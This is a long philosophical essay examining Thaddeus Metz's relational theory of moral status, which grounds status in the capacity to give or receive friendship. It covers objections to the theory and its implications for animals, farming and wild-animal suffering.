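# Relational accounts of moral status and beings that can receive friendship but not return it

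## What moral status is and what might ground it

A being has moral status when others owe it duties for its own sake. Normal adult human beings have moral status if anything does, and dogs and newborn babies seem to have it too. Someone who kicks a dog for fun or leaves a newborn out in the cold does something wrong, and most people would explain why by talking about the dog or the baby. But neither can treat us as we ought to treat them. A newborn does not yet understand that other people's lives can go well or badly. A dog may be affectionate, but it is doubtful whether it can help a person out of concern for how that person's life is going. This raises the question of what our duties to them rest on.

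Philosophers have mostly grounded moral status in something within the being itself, such as its ability to feel pain or to reason. A smaller number ground it in how the being can relate to others. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in South Africa who draws on sub-Saharan ideas about community, has the most developed theory of this second kind. On his theory, a being that can receive friendship but not return it has some moral status, though less than a being that can do both.

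### Direct duties, indirect duties and final value

To have moral status is to be something that people can wrong, because they can owe it direct duties, meaning duties owed to the being itself. Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, explains the concept with a football. A person might have a duty not to destroy the ball, but nobody can wrong a ball, so she owes that duty to its owner, and her duty concerning the ball is only indirect.

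It is not always obvious whether a duty is direct or indirect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Kant argued that we should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead us to mistreat human beings. That would make the duty to spare a dog indirect. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) object to such accounts with the case of someone who beats a bird to death. The bird has no owner and poses no threat, and nobody else will ever find out. The beating still seems wrong, and they conclude that the person wrongs the bird. A Kantian could reply that even a secret beating coarsens the person who does it, but would then have to explain why beating a carpet does not. That seems hard to do without mentioning what the beating is like for the bird.

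DeGrazia and Millum claim that only beings with interests can have moral status, because things can go better or worse only for them. Some defenders of plants and ecosystems reject this claim or stretch the word "interest" to cover a tree's need for water.

Moral status also differs from the special obligations that come with particular relationships. A father has at least two reasons not to kill his daughter: she is his child, and she has moral status. Only the second is also a reason for everyone else not to kill her. A theory that grounds moral status in relationships has to preserve this impartiality, and it isn't obvious in advance that it can.

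Something has final value if it is good for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. Metz's examples, in a chapter of Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), include scientific laws that unify a wide range of phenomena, and original and beautiful pieces of music. Both are plausibly good in this way, yet it would be odd to think that we owe a law or a piece of music anything. So showing that a thing has final value is not enough to show that it has moral status. Metz adds that a thing can be good for its own sake because of how it relates to other things, a point that any relational theory needs. Rarity may increase something's final value, and whether a thing is rare depends on what else exists.

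### Whether moral status comes in degrees

Many philosophers think that some beings have more moral status than others. They call the highest degree full moral status and any lower degree partial moral status. On the usual understanding, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full status involves a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. The presumption normally holds even when killing the being would save several others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. Partial status might then involve weaker reasons of the same kinds, or fewer kinds of reason. For example, there might be a reason not to hurt a chicken but no reason not to kill it.

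Metz gives two arguments that moral status comes in degrees. In the first, a bus driver must run over either a mouse or a normal adult human being. She should hit the mouse, and Metz thinks the best explanation is that the mouse has a lower moral status. In the second, many people, including many vegetarians, see something respectful in using every part of a buffalo once someone has killed it. But it is horrific for a Nazi to use the body of a murdered Jew in the same way, turning hair into pillow stuffing and fat into soap. Metz thinks a difference in moral status explains this difference in our judgments too.

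The bus case has a rival explanation. DeGrazia and Millum, who are not discussing Metz, argue that death ordinarily takes more from a person than from an animal, because the person loses relationships and unfinished projects and has deeper psychological ties to the future. If they are right, the driver should spare the person even if the mouse's interests count equally. Equal consideration of interests means giving the same weight to two beings' interests when they have roughly the same thing at stake, so it does not require treating a mouse and a person alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise cautions against inferring a higher status from a stronger reason to save. It mentions Jeff McMahan, who accepts that death is much less bad for most animals but has separate grounds for thinking that their status is lower.

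To tell the two explanations apart, we need a case with equal stakes. Suppose that the mouse and the person would each feel the same amount of pain, with no lasting effects, and the driver can spare only one of them. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, holds that animals count morally but have a lower status than people, and that how bad a pain is depends partly on who feels it. The opposing view, unitarianism, is that the same interests count equally in any being that has them. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Kagan's book, rejects his premises that moral standing ultimately rests on agency and that unitarianism demands too much of us. Intuitions about equal pain are probably much less firm than intuitions about the bus. If so, that is some reason to suspect that the difference in harm explains much of the intuition in the bus case.

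The buffalo argument is harder to answer in this way, since the dead have nothing left to lose. But people, unlike buffalo, have wishes about what happens to their remains and leave relatives who care. In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz himself finds it fairly convincing that our duties concerning corpses are indirect, owed either to the living relatives or to the person who once had the body. If we owe them to the relatives, we learn little from the example about degrees of status. If we owe them to the person who died, a difference in status between that person and the buffalo could still be part of the explanation.

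DeGrazia and Millum also argue against degrees of moral status as such. In their view, giving a cat's suffering less weight than an equal amount of a person's suffering could be justified only by a difference that bears on how much suffering matters. They do not think that autonomy, moral agency or species membership is such a difference. They are also wary of relying on majority opinion, because the people judging benefit from the conclusion that animals matter less.

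They also argue that if greater psychological complexity raises a monkey above a turtle and a person above a monkey, it ought to raise some people above others too, which very few of us will accept. One can avoid this by drawing a line at personhood and counting everyone above it as equal, but then one has to explain why differences matter at the line and nowhere else. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes the more general point that properties such as sentience come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both its choice of property and how much of it is enough. Finally, if a sophisticated mental trait is what raises people above cats, newborns are left out because they lack it, and appealing to their potential to acquire it would raise embryos above cats as well.

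These arguments seem strong against ranking beings by mental power. Whether they work as well against ranking them by capacity for friendship depends on what that capacity involves.

Part of the dispute is about words. DeGrazia (1991) accepted equal consideration but still believed in differences of status, because he found it staggering to deny that there is more reason to save a person in a lifeboat than a trout. Thirty years later, he and Millum treat equal consideration as roughly equivalent to equal status. Yet they also hold that persons have rights against being traded off for the greater good and that sentient beings with no awareness of themselves over time do not. Another philosopher might well say that this gives persons a higher status. Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, thinks that the opposition between unitarian and hierarchical views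 has less practical relevance than it appears to have. It does matter, though, for beings that can receive care but not return it, because without degrees of status they have either the same status as we do or none.

### Individualist, holist and relational answers

Metz sorts theories of moral status into three families, according to the sort of property on which status depends.

Individualism is the view that a being's moral status depends on its intrinsic properties, meaning properties internal to it that involve no essential connection to any other being. Most familiar theories are individualist. Welfarists, including utilitarians, ground status in the capacity for pleasure and pain or for having preferences. Dogs and newborns easily qualify, but critics such as Metz object that a mouse then has the same status as a human being. Kantians appeal instead to rationality or autonomy, which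 secures the status of adult human beings but gives dogs none, so that anyone who tortures a dog wrongs at most other people. Tom Regan's criterion is being the "subject of a life", which roughly means having attitudes towards one's own past and future. Metz finds it hard to accept that many animals would then be the equals of human beings. Biocentrists such as Paul Taylor extend equal status to every living organism, so a thistle has the same status as a human being.

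Most people apparently want a theory that gives newborns full moral status and dogs less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the commonsense view, includes people with severe cognitive impairments among those with full status, and concludes after a long survey that no existing account fully supports the view. Accounts that require sophisticated capacities exclude newborns, while accounts that require only simple ones give dogs equal status. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, traces the claim that some human beings lack full moral status mainly to accounts that rely on individual attributes.

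Holists hold that the bearers of moral status are groups, such as species or ecosystems. A group here is a discrete collection of things that are near one another, similar or interdependent. Aldo Leopold's land ethic is the standard example of holism. On a purely holist theory, no individual has moral status in its own right, so someone who tortures a stray dog wrongs nothing as long as the species and the ecosystem are unharmed. This implication is hard to accept, especially if the victim is a newborn.

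On a relational theory, moral status depends on some kind of interaction between one being and another. The interaction may be causal, as when one being helps another, or it may involve one being's attitudes towards the other, as in sympathy. This differs from holism because having a relationship is not the same as belonging to a group. Elephants in Kenya and India belong to the same biological group but never interact, while a guide and the tourists who pay him for an elephant ride have a relationship without forming a group. So an individual can have status on a relational theory without belonging to a larger group.

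The best-known relational theory in Western philosophy is Nel Noddings's 1984 version of the ethic of care. As Metz reads her, a being has moral status insofar as it does or would respond to someone who cares for it. A newborn who settles when her father picks her up therefore has moral status, but a starving stranger in a distant country does not if he will never be able to respond to the person who could feed him. Nor does a patient with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer respond to care. Metz finds these exclusions unacceptable. He notes that later versions of the ethic of care usually drop the requirement of a response, but he thinks they replace it with nothing as definite. Theories that tie status to membership of an existing community have a similar problem with hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement.

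Metz bases moral status on the relationships a being could have, given its nature, whether as giver or recipient. On this view, a being has at least partial status if ordinary human beings could show it solidarity, which means roughly helping it out of sympathy and for its own sake, even if it could not do the same for them. The ability to give solidarity might ground moral status because a being that can care about others has a power that seems to call for respect. Being able to receive it requires much less of a being, so it is harder to see why that should ground even partial status. One may also suspect that whatever makes a dog or a newborn a possible recipient, perhaps just the fact that its life can go well or badly for it, already gives us all the reason we need to treat it well.

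## Metz's account of status as a capacity for friendly relationship

Metz turned to possible relationships because theories based on actual ones seemed to him to leave out beings that clearly have moral status.

### Theories that rest on actual relationships

In Noddings's early ethic of care, the force of a duty depends on whether a relationship already exists. If it does, or if someone has addressed us, we must respond with care whatever we want. Otherwise, we must care only if we wish to enter a relationship or are able to. In either case, the other must be able to respond. Metz points out that this leaves out wild animals, as well as starving strangers and unresponsive patients. On this version of the theory, a company that drains a marsh does not wrong the otters it kills if they have never encountered a human being.

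Sub-Saharan moral thought offers other starting points. A common saying in the region is that a person is a person through other persons. "Person" here is a term of praise. People become more fully persons by living well with others, so personhood comes in degrees and is close to what Western philosophers call virtue. Metz considers two theories of moral status that writers in this tradition bring to mind, though he doesn't claim they hold them. Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, described social harmony as the greatest good, which might suggest that harmonious relationships themselves have moral status. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti wrote that the community defines the person, not any isolated quality such as rationality or memory. That might suggest that individuals have moral status, but only as members of a community.

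Hermits have no moral status on either theory. If status belongs to harmonious relationships, someone on bad terms with all his neighbours also has none. He may well be less of a person in the African sense, since he treats people badly, but his neighbours would still wrong him if they burned down his house. Metz thinks Menkiti's remarks shift between moral status and this sense of personhood, because Western philosophers have proposed rationality and memory as grounds of moral status, not as virtues.

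Metz blames all these exclusions on the demand for an actual relationship. This seems right for the theories suggested by Tutu and Menkiti, but it fits Noddings less well, since her theory already covers beings that would respond if someone cared for them. Her theory excludes the patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease because it demands a response. So Metz not only replaces actual relationships with possible ones, but also counts relationships in which only one side does anything friendly. The second change lets in beings that can receive friendship but not return it.

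### Identity and solidarity

A friendly relationship, for Metz, combines identity and solidarity. Woodard, in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, finds four parts in each. Suppose Ana and Ben look after a garden together. Ana identifies with Ben if she thinks of the two of them as a "we", enjoys belonging with him, coordinates her actions with his aims, and does so for his sake or for the sake of their relationship. She shows him solidarity if she pays attention to how he is doing and what he wants, sympathises with him, acts to improve his condition, and does so out of compassion or altruism. Improving his condition can include helping him become a better person as well as making him happier.

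Each attitude has an opposite. Ana might see Ben as a rival and try to frustrate his plans instead of identifying with him. She might be cruel to him, or not care how he is, instead of showing solidarity.

Neither identity nor solidarity is enough by itself. In *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, Coates explains why with two cases that draw on Metz's 2022 book, *A Relational Moral Theory*. The members of a corporation may think of themselves as a "we" and work together smoothly without caring about one another's good. This could still count as identity in the full sense, which includes acting for the others' sake or for the relationship's, because colleagues could be devoted to working together and still take little interest in how each other's lives are going. Philanthropy can involve solidarity without identity. A donor who pays for a village's well out of real sympathy, but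 feels no connection with the villagers, relates to them more like a parent than a friend. Family members at their best have both attitudes.

"Friendly" is therefore a technical term, and Coates reports that Metz does not think any English word fits perfectly. "Friendly" and "loving" can suggest an intimate or long-lasting relationship, which Metz does not require. "Harmonious" can suggest that force is never compatible with the relationship, and "communal" that the group comes before the individual. Metz settles on "friendliness" as the least misleading word for Western readers. Both components come in degrees, since one can feel more or less togetherness with someone and care more or less about them.

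### Subjects, objects and the three tiers

A being can be a subject of a friendly relationship if it can itself identify with others and show them solidarity. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2025) makes the cooperation this involves more demanding than it had seemed. The being must be aware of another's mind as distinct from its own, and must restrain its own inclinations in order to advance what it takes to be the other's ends. Ants that carry a leaf together presumably meet neither requirement.

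Being an object of a friendly relationship requires much less. Characteristic human beings must be able to think of the being as part of a "we", support its goals, sympathise with it and make its life go better or worse. The being need not respond to any of this or even be able to notice it.

This gives three tiers. Beings that can be both subjects and objects, including nearly all human persons, have full moral status, and Metz ascribes dignity to them. Beings that can only be objects have partial moral status, and Metz puts most animals in this tier, perhaps with some qualification for apes. Anything that can be neither has no moral status. Metz's examples in his chapter for Tosam and Masitera are rocks, shrubs and mosquitoes. The tiers matter most in conflicts, where the urgent interests of a being with full status take priority over those of a being with partial status.

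As Woodard explains, the theory holds that we should honour the capacity for friendship rather than produce as much friendship as possible. So it would normally be wrong to betray one friend to bring about two new friendships between other people. Honouring the capacity involves not stunting it in others, relating to them in a friendly way, and helping them to do the same with third parties.

We usually value capacities for what people do with them, and Woodard finds it puzzling that the capacity for friendly relationship should have the highest value of all unless it gets that value from actual friendships. Metz needs the capacity to have this value even when it is never used, because on his account a hermit who never uses it still has full status. Woodard replies that the claim should be plausible apart from its usefulness to the theory.

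Woodard also doubts that the capacity to give friendship should make a being's interests count for more. Suppose that Agent is by nature able to act, but some accident prevents her from ever doing so, and that Patient has no capacity to act at all. If we can give an equal benefit to only one of them, Metz's theory implies that we should choose Agent, and Woodard cannot see why. Metz might compare Agent to someone who spends his whole life in solitary confinement, which nobody thinks lowers his status. This seems a good reason to give Agent the same status as us, but it doesn't explain why Patient's status should be lower, which is what Woodard was asking.

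### What a being can do by its nature

Metz counts a being as capable of friendly relationship if it could take part in one without any change to its nature. An obstacle that could disappear without such a change is contingent and does not affect the being's moral status.

Metz lists several contingent obstacles to being a subject. Someone may be asleep, drunk or too sick to help anyone, may not know what would benefit others, or may choose not to sympathise. Obstacles to being an object can also be contingent, as when people don't know that the being exists, have false beliefs about it, or find it frightening or disgusting. Such obstacles don't affect a being's status, so a whale that no one has seen has the same status as one that thousands of tourists have photographed.

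An obstacle that is part of a being's nature is not contingent. A rock cannot be an object of friendship, because nothing can make its life better or worse. Someone who is genetically unable to act for the sake of others cannot be a subject of friendship. Metz bases moral status on capacity rather than potential, which is the prospect of acquiring a capacity later.

It is not always clear which side of this line an obstacle falls on. Being too sick to help others is contingent, but Metz gives partial status to people who cannot identify with others because of dementia, which is also an illness. Perhaps the difference is that dementia destroys the capacity itself, whereas a fever only stops someone from using it. In that case, "nature" must mean something like how an individual is currently constituted, since dementia does not change what kind of being a person is. How permanent and severe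 a loss has to be also becomes important, and the contrast between sleep and genetics does not settle that.

Disgust raises a similar problem. One man's disgust at rats is a fact about him and does not affect their status. But Metz also allows that fish may be less able to be objects of friendship because of "the dispositions of human nature", so a widespread and deep-seated aversion might lower an animal's status. Metz specifies that we should compare animals using full information about them, which would remove any aversion that rests on ignorance. It is less clear whether an aversion that survived full information would lower an animal's status.

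### Why characteristic human beings

Human nature matters to the account because an object of friendship is something that characteristic human beings can befriend, whether or not a particular person can. A man who is unable to feel anything for dogs still owes them what everyone else does, and a woman does not give her car moral status by adoring it. This helps Metz meet the requirement of impartiality that any relational theory faces, because a dog's status is the same for everyone and people have duties to it even if they have no relationship with it.

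Actual relationships are still evidence of this capacity. If human beings often form close relationships with a certain kind of being, they are presumably able to. The absence of such relationships is weaker evidence that they are unable to, because people may fail to befriend an animal that they could easily befriend if they tried.

In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz explains that he takes human beings as the reference point because he is giving an account only of what human agents owe to others. He leaves open what moral status would be from the standpoint of other agents. He also denies that the theory favours human beings as such, since any being with the right capacities would have the corresponding status, whatever its species. That seems correct for status as a subject. Status as an object, though, depends on our nature as well as the being's own, so two animals with equally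 rich lives could differ in status because human beings take more easily to one of them.

### Only large differences count

Partial status comes in degrees, since people can identify with some animals more fully than with others. But Metz does not want every slight difference in capacity to produce a difference in status. If human beings could befriend dogs much more fully than mice, dogs would have a higher status than mice. If they could befriend dogs only marginally more fully than cats, cats would be "pulled into" the same orbit as dogs and have the same status. As Coates states the rule, two beings differ in status if and only if they differ substantially in their capacity for friendly relations with people.

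The scores below illustrate how the rule works. They are invented, and Metz does not offer any. Each score represents the degree to which characteristic human beings can befriend an animal, on a scale from 0 to 100. A difference of at least 25 points counts as large here.

| Animal | Invented score | Gap from the animal above | Gap from the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90 | – | – |
| Cat | 80 | 10 | 10 |
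| Rabbit | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Mouse | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Goldfish | 50 | 10 | 40 |

No animal differs greatly from its neighbour, so the rule implies that the dog has the same status as the cat, the cat the same as the rabbit, and so on down to the goldfish. It follows that the dog and the goldfish have equal status. But they are 40 points apart, so the rule also implies that the dog's status is higher, which is a contradiction. Choosing a different number for "large" would not help, because one could always add animals to the chain until each step fell below it.

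The obvious solution is to have cut-off points. With a cut-off at 65, the dog, the cat and the rabbit share one level, and the mouse and the goldfish share a lower one. This is consistent, but a 10-point difference now gives the rabbit a higher status than the mouse, while the 20-point difference between the dog and the rabbit has no effect. So it is no longer true that only large differences count. The image of orbits does not help us place the cut-off either, because if dogs are at the centre of one orbit and goldfish at the centre of another, the rabbit is halfway between them.

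Cut-offs would be less arbitrary if the actual scores fell into clusters with wide gaps between them. Whether they do is an empirical question, but with so many animal species, it would be surprising if the gaps were wide everywhere. The boundary between full and partial status may be less arbitrary, at least between typical adult humans and other living animals. Metz accepts that some primates may show the beginnings of concern for others, but he thinks typical human persons have a markedly richer capacity for it. However, children acquire this capacity gradually, and some of our extinct ancestors probably had an intermediate form of it.

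Alternatively, one could keep the rule and stop thinking of degrees of status as levels. We would then compare beings only in pairs, and accept that the dog can equal the rabbit, and the rabbit the mouse, without the dog equalling the mouse. This has strange results when there are more than two candidates. If we can save either the rabbit or the mouse from a fire, we may choose either. If the dog is also in the fire and we can still save only one animal, we may not choose the mouse, because the dog has a higher status than the mouse, but we may still choose the rabbit. Adding the dog makes it wrong to choose the mouse, although nothing about the mouse or the rabbit has changed. This may be acceptable, but it does not fit well with the image of animals sharing an orbit, and cut-offs with somewhat vague boundaries are probably closer to what Metz wants.

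### An exceptionally loving person

At the end of his 2012 article, Metz lists some questions he did not have space to answer. One is whether his theory entails that "a stereotypical Mother Teresa" has a higher moral status than the rest of us. It may seem to, if status increases with the capacity for friendship.

However, an exceptionally loving person is exceptional in large part because of what she does. Other people may have the same capacity for love but use it less, and choosing not to sympathise is one of the contingent obstacles that do not affect moral status. Metz also distinguishes moral status from virtue, or personhood in the African sense, and such a person plainly has more virtue. Even if she was born with a somewhat greater capacity for love than most people, a small difference would not give her a higher status.

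The harder case is someone whose capacity is by nature far greater than ours. Philosophers have discussed using genetic modification to make people more sympathetic and cooperative, so the case is not entirely fanciful. Metz opposes such enhancement, partly because he thinks it would create distance between people. He says he would find it off-putting to befriend someone with so pure a nature. But if people were enhanced anyway, and large differences in capacity always make a difference to status, the enhanced people would have a higher status than we do, and we might have to give way to them in emergencies as mice now give way to us.

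Metz could avoid this by treating full status as a ceiling. In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, any being that can in principle be both subject and object has the highest status there is, which suggests that nothing could rank above it. The ceiling protects equality among human persons, but it needs a justification. Large differences in capacity would affect status everywhere below the threshold for full status but not above it, and DeGrazia and Millum raise the same complaint against theories that draw a line at personhood. One possible answer is that once a being can care about others for their own sake, it has everything that calls for the highest respect, and being better at it adds nothing. But then the kind of capacity would determine status at the top of the scale, and the amount would matter only lower down.

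### How the account developed, and whether it is African

Metz first analysed community as identity and solidarity in a 2007 article. In 2010 he suggested very briefly that moral status might depend on the capacity for such community, and he worked the idea out in the article that appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2012. In *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status* (2017), Molefe gave four reasons to doubt that the account is plausible. Metz made the account part of a general theory of right action in *A Relational Moral Theory*, which requires us to respect the capacity for friendly relationship. His 2023 chapter answers Molefe and several later critics, and his 2025 article replies to contributors to a journal issue on the book. The basic account has changed little over this time.

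Metz describes the account as African because it draws on three ideas that are prominent in sub-Saharan philosophy: human dignity, community and a great chain of being. In the traditional chain, a divine energy or vital force runs through everything. Minerals have the least of it, followed by plants, animals and human beings, and ancestors who still live imperceptibly on Earth have more than we do. Metz keeps a ranking but bases it on the capacity for friendly relationship instead of vital force. He leaves out ancestors, and plants no longer rank above rocks, since neither has any moral status in his account.

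Metz sets aside vital force, ancestors and God because claims about them are hard to support with evidence, or at least have no counterpart in other major traditions. Edwin Etieyibo, a specialist in African philosophy, objects to making African morality "less African" and accuses Metz of cultural imperialism. Metz replies that every long-standing tradition has both insights and gaps, and that he has also urged the West to become less Western. As an example of something to leave behind, he gives the approval of separate educational and employment opportunities for men and women. This shows why one might be selective, but it doesn't settle whether to set ancestors aside. A theory that relies on ancestors will persuade fewer people because they have no counterpart elsewhere, but the lack of a counterpart is not evidence that they don't exist.

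In *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, Mofolo concludes that Metz deliberately left out metaphysics and religion to produce a theory he could defend both in and outside Africa. Mofolo also concludes that metaphysics and religion remain relevant to African moral thought. Metz claims only that the ideas he uses are more prominent in Africa than in most other places, much as baseball is American although people in Japan and Cuba play it.

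Carman (2024) raises another doubt about the label, arguing that the theory is not true to key communitarian values because it requires us to honour a capacity that individuals have. Metz needs this feature, because without it the hermit would have no moral status. But it also means that someone who has never had a relationship with anyone can have the highest moral status, which is a surprising result for a theory that began with the saying that a person is a person through other persons.

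## Animals that can receive friendship but not return it

Most animals are in Metz's middle tier. The more fully people can befriend them, the more status they have within it. How much that status matters depends on what we should do when their interests conflict with ours.

### A dog, a pig, a shark and a trout

It helps to apply Metz's four conditions for receiving friendship (a sense of "we", support for goals, sympathy, and benefit or harm) species by species, which Metz does not do.

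A dog easily meets all of these conditions. Someone who takes her dog to the park thinks of the outing as something they do together. She throws the ball it wants to chase, feels sorry for it when it limps, and pays a vet to treat its paw.

Pigs are not very different from dogs. A pig can get to know its keeper, who can give it straw to root in, notice when it is frightened and calm it down. Most people never spend time with pigs, but this obstacle is contingent, so it doesn't lower pigs' status. Since only large differences affect status, pigs probably have the same status as dogs, which makes it harder to justify eating pigs while keeping dogs as pets.

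Sharks are a harder case. In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz names them as possible objects of friendship, along with giraffes and otters. A diver can help a shark by cutting it out of a net, which also serves its goal of getting away. He can feel sympathy for a shark that fishermen have thrown back without its fins. But a sense of togetherness is hard to enjoy with an animal that might bite. A particular diver's fear is a contingent obstacle, but the danger comes from the nature of sharks and humans.

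A trout is harmless, but a friend can do less for it. We can keep its stream clean and avoid hooking it, but it seems to have few goals. We can also learn almost nothing from its face and voice, so sympathizing with it takes more imagination.

The shark and the trout show that one animal may be easy to help but hard to feel close to, while the opposite may be true of another. Metz does not say how to combine these conditions into a single degree of befriendability, so there may be no definite answer to which of two such animals has the higher status.

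### From apes down to mosquitoes

In 2012, Metz ranked chimpanzees and gorillas highest among animals in moral status, because they may be able to give friendship to some extent. Most other warm-blooded animals come next, since they have a substantial ability to receive it. Fish come lower, because they are less sentient or because human beings are less disposed to befriend them. Warm blood is only a rough guide, since it groups chickens with dogs and would place an octopus that recognises its keeper below both.

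Mosquitoes, fruit flies and bacteria have no moral status on this account because, according to Metz, they have neither aims we could support nor a welfare we could protect. He is less certain about the exact boundary. In 2017 he wrote that insects "probably" fall outside it, and in 2025 he put a question mark after arachnids.

A mosquito looking for blood seems to have an aim in the loose sense that a root growing towards water has one, but Metz now speaks of animals with intentions. Whether mosquitoes have intentions, or feel anything, is a question for biologists. If they can suffer, the account would give them partial status without needing any change. We could presumably still kill them to prevent malaria, but it would be harder to justify killing one to avoid an itch.

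### Two rules for conflicts

Metz has two rules for conflicts between beings of different status. It is wrong to sacrifice the urgent interests of a being with partial status for the trivial interests of one with full status. It is also wrong to sacrifice the urgent interests of a being with full status for the urgent interests of one with partial status. Staying alive is an urgent interest, and enjoying a pleasant taste is a trivial one.

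These rules go beyond the ranking, though he calls them corollaries of it. One could accept that people rank above pigs and still think that even the smallest human interest comes first. Two critics, Samuel and Fayemi, attributed roughly that view to Metz. The first rule is incompatible with that view and gives animals most of their protection.

In *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values*, Metz (2017) uses the second rule to explain a case in which he, the reader and a pig are all starving and he has a gun. He may shoot the pig to feed the two people, but he may not shoot the reader to feed himself and the pig. Metz thinks the best explanation is that pigs have a lower status. He argues that theories giving the pig and the reader equal status imply that he should choose between them at random.

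That last step is not yet justified, because the reader, like the person in the bus case, may have more to lose. But the pig case is stronger in one respect. If the reader had an illness that would kill her within a month, and the pig could live another ten years, most of us would still think it wrong to shoot her, although she would arguably have less to lose. A right not to be killed for other people's benefit would explain this, and DeGrazia and Millum accept such rights without calling them a higher status.

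The first rule applies to farming. According to Metz, factory farming chickens for meat would be justifiable if people had no other source of protein, but not if they had enough protein from plants. However, human needs take priority only where harming the animals is necessary, so factory farming would be justifiable only if people also had no kinder way to raise chickens. In practice, the case for factory farming is weaker still, because farmers usually feed chickens maize and soya, which people can eat themselves.

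Metz applies the same reasoning to crops. A community may clear land where many animals live if it must do so to feed itself, but not merely to offer shoppers a slightly different kind of maize. Hunting for sport and testing cosmetics on animals are wrong for the same reason. Hunting can be more complicated if the hunter's fee pays for a village clinic, since the villagers' interest is not trivial even if the hunter's is.

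The table shows which conflicts the rules cover if we add interests of moderate importance, such as an interest in keeping a particular job when other work is available. "Person" means the person's interest comes first, and "animal" means the animal's does.

| | Animal's interest is urgent | Animal's interest is middling | Animal's interest is trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's interest is urgent | Person | Person | Person |
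| Person's interest is middling | Open | Open | Open |
| Person's interest is trivial | Animal | Open | Open |

We can settle some of the open cases by common sense. If a person has a moderate interest at stake and an animal only a trivial one, the person's should presumably come first. It is harder to decide when the human interest is moderate and the animal's is urgent, and much of the real dispute about animals concerns such cases. For example, a fisherman could retrain as a builder. He would lose money and a way of life that he loves, but if he keeps fishing, the fish he catches will lose their lives.

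The rules also don't account for numbers. Under them, one person comes before one pig, but they don't settle whether one person comes before a thousand pigs, or whether to accept a tiny risk to a person to save a herd. If the second rule holds whatever the numbers, no amount of animal suffering could outweigh one person's urgent need. If it stops applying at some point, we need to know roughly where. Metz says that he has no algorithm for weighing the interests of many animals against one another, and he doesn't offer one for weighing them against a person's interests either.

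### Whether other theories do worse

Metz claims that the main rival theories cannot meet three requirements together: that both animals and human beings have moral status, that human beings have more of it, and that a single kind of reason explains both facts. In support of the first, he considers someone who microwaves a live cat for fun, and argues that what makes this wrong most plausibly has to do with the cat.

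Kant's theory fails the first requirement because it makes our duties concerning the cat indirect. Other Kantian theories need not fail it. Christine Korsgaard, for example, has argued that we owe duties to animals directly, because valuing our own good commits us to valuing theirs.

Utilitarians, Regan and Taylor all meet the first requirement but not the second. Many of them would not consider this a failure, because they reject the second requirement. Metz's partial answer is that he started from particular cases, such as the one with the pig, which he thinks a difference in status best explains, rather than from the general intuition that people have a higher status. The strength of the second requirement therefore depends on how good that explanation is.

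The third requirement is aimed at pluralists, such as Christopher Stone and Mary Anne Warren, who think that several features ground moral status, including rationality, sentience and actual relationships. Metz prefers a theory with one ground because, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. But simplicity only breaks ties, so it is no objection to a pluralist theory that fits the cases better.

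It is also debatable whether Metz's own theory has a single ground. He says that being able to take part in friendly relationships is one property, which people have more fully than animals. But giving and receiving friendship are very different abilities. A painter and a bowl of fruit can both take part in the making of a still life, but it would be odd to say that they share one ability and the painter has more of it. Metz could reply that the value of friendship unifies the two abilities, since friendship needs someone to receive it as well as someone to give it. This reply is reasonable, but it only gives a shared explanation of why the two abilities matter and doesn't show that they are one property.

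The more serious omission is a theory like Kagan's, in which status rises with a being's mental capacities. Animals then have some status and people have more, for the same kind of reason. Such a theory seems to meet all three requirements without mentioning relationships. Metz's advantage over it must therefore lie elsewhere, mainly in the case of human beings whose mental capacities are no greater than an animal's.

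### Cooperation, extinction and life in the wild

Darrel Moellendorf, an environmental ethicist, objects in the journal issue on Metz's book that wild animals cooperate with people more than Metz allows. In parts of Africa, birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people open the nests with tools, and the birds eat the wax. People have also reportedly hunted or fished with dolphins, wolves and orcas. If these animals can be subjects of friendship, and some human beings cannot, it is hard to see how every human being could have a higher status than every animal.

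Metz replied in 2025 that he doubts the studies of wolves and orcas show cooperation by his stricter definition. His doubt seems right about honeyguides too, since the bird gains from the arrangement and need not know that the person wants honey. However, Moellendorf could accept that honeyguides are not subjects and still say that people can do more together with them than Metz assumes, which would make them better objects of friendship. Metz agrees that we can befriend animals to a significant degree and maintains only that we can befriend human beings much more fully.

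Moellendorf also argues that an account of what we owe to individual animals is of little help in understanding mass extinction. When a species is down to its last fifty members, each death matters more than when there were millions, because it brings the end of the species closer. But each animal has the same moral status as its ancestors.

Metz does not think we have direct duties to species, and neither does Moellendorf. His answer is that people and other animals depend on biodiversity, so we have strong reasons to protect it for their sake. This works well for a species whose loss would disrupt a whole ecosystem, but less well for a rare toad on a remote island that nothing else depends on. We would still have reason not to kill the toads, but apparently no more reason than if there were millions of them.

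The objection about wilderness is harder to answer. Metz holds, roughly, that we ought to commune with a being because we can. In his book he accepts that this view seems to permit, and may even require, bringing some wild animals closer to us, for instance by domesticating them. He adds that friendliness will often mean leaving them alone, since interfering could subordinate them or make their lives worse.

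Moellendorf thinks this underestimates how bad life in the wild is. Many animals die before they are old enough to breed, often because a predator eats them. A friend who could prevent this would surely want to. If we took friendship with wild animals seriously, we might have to separate predators from prey and feed them all, which would turn the wilderness into a collection of large, humane zoos.

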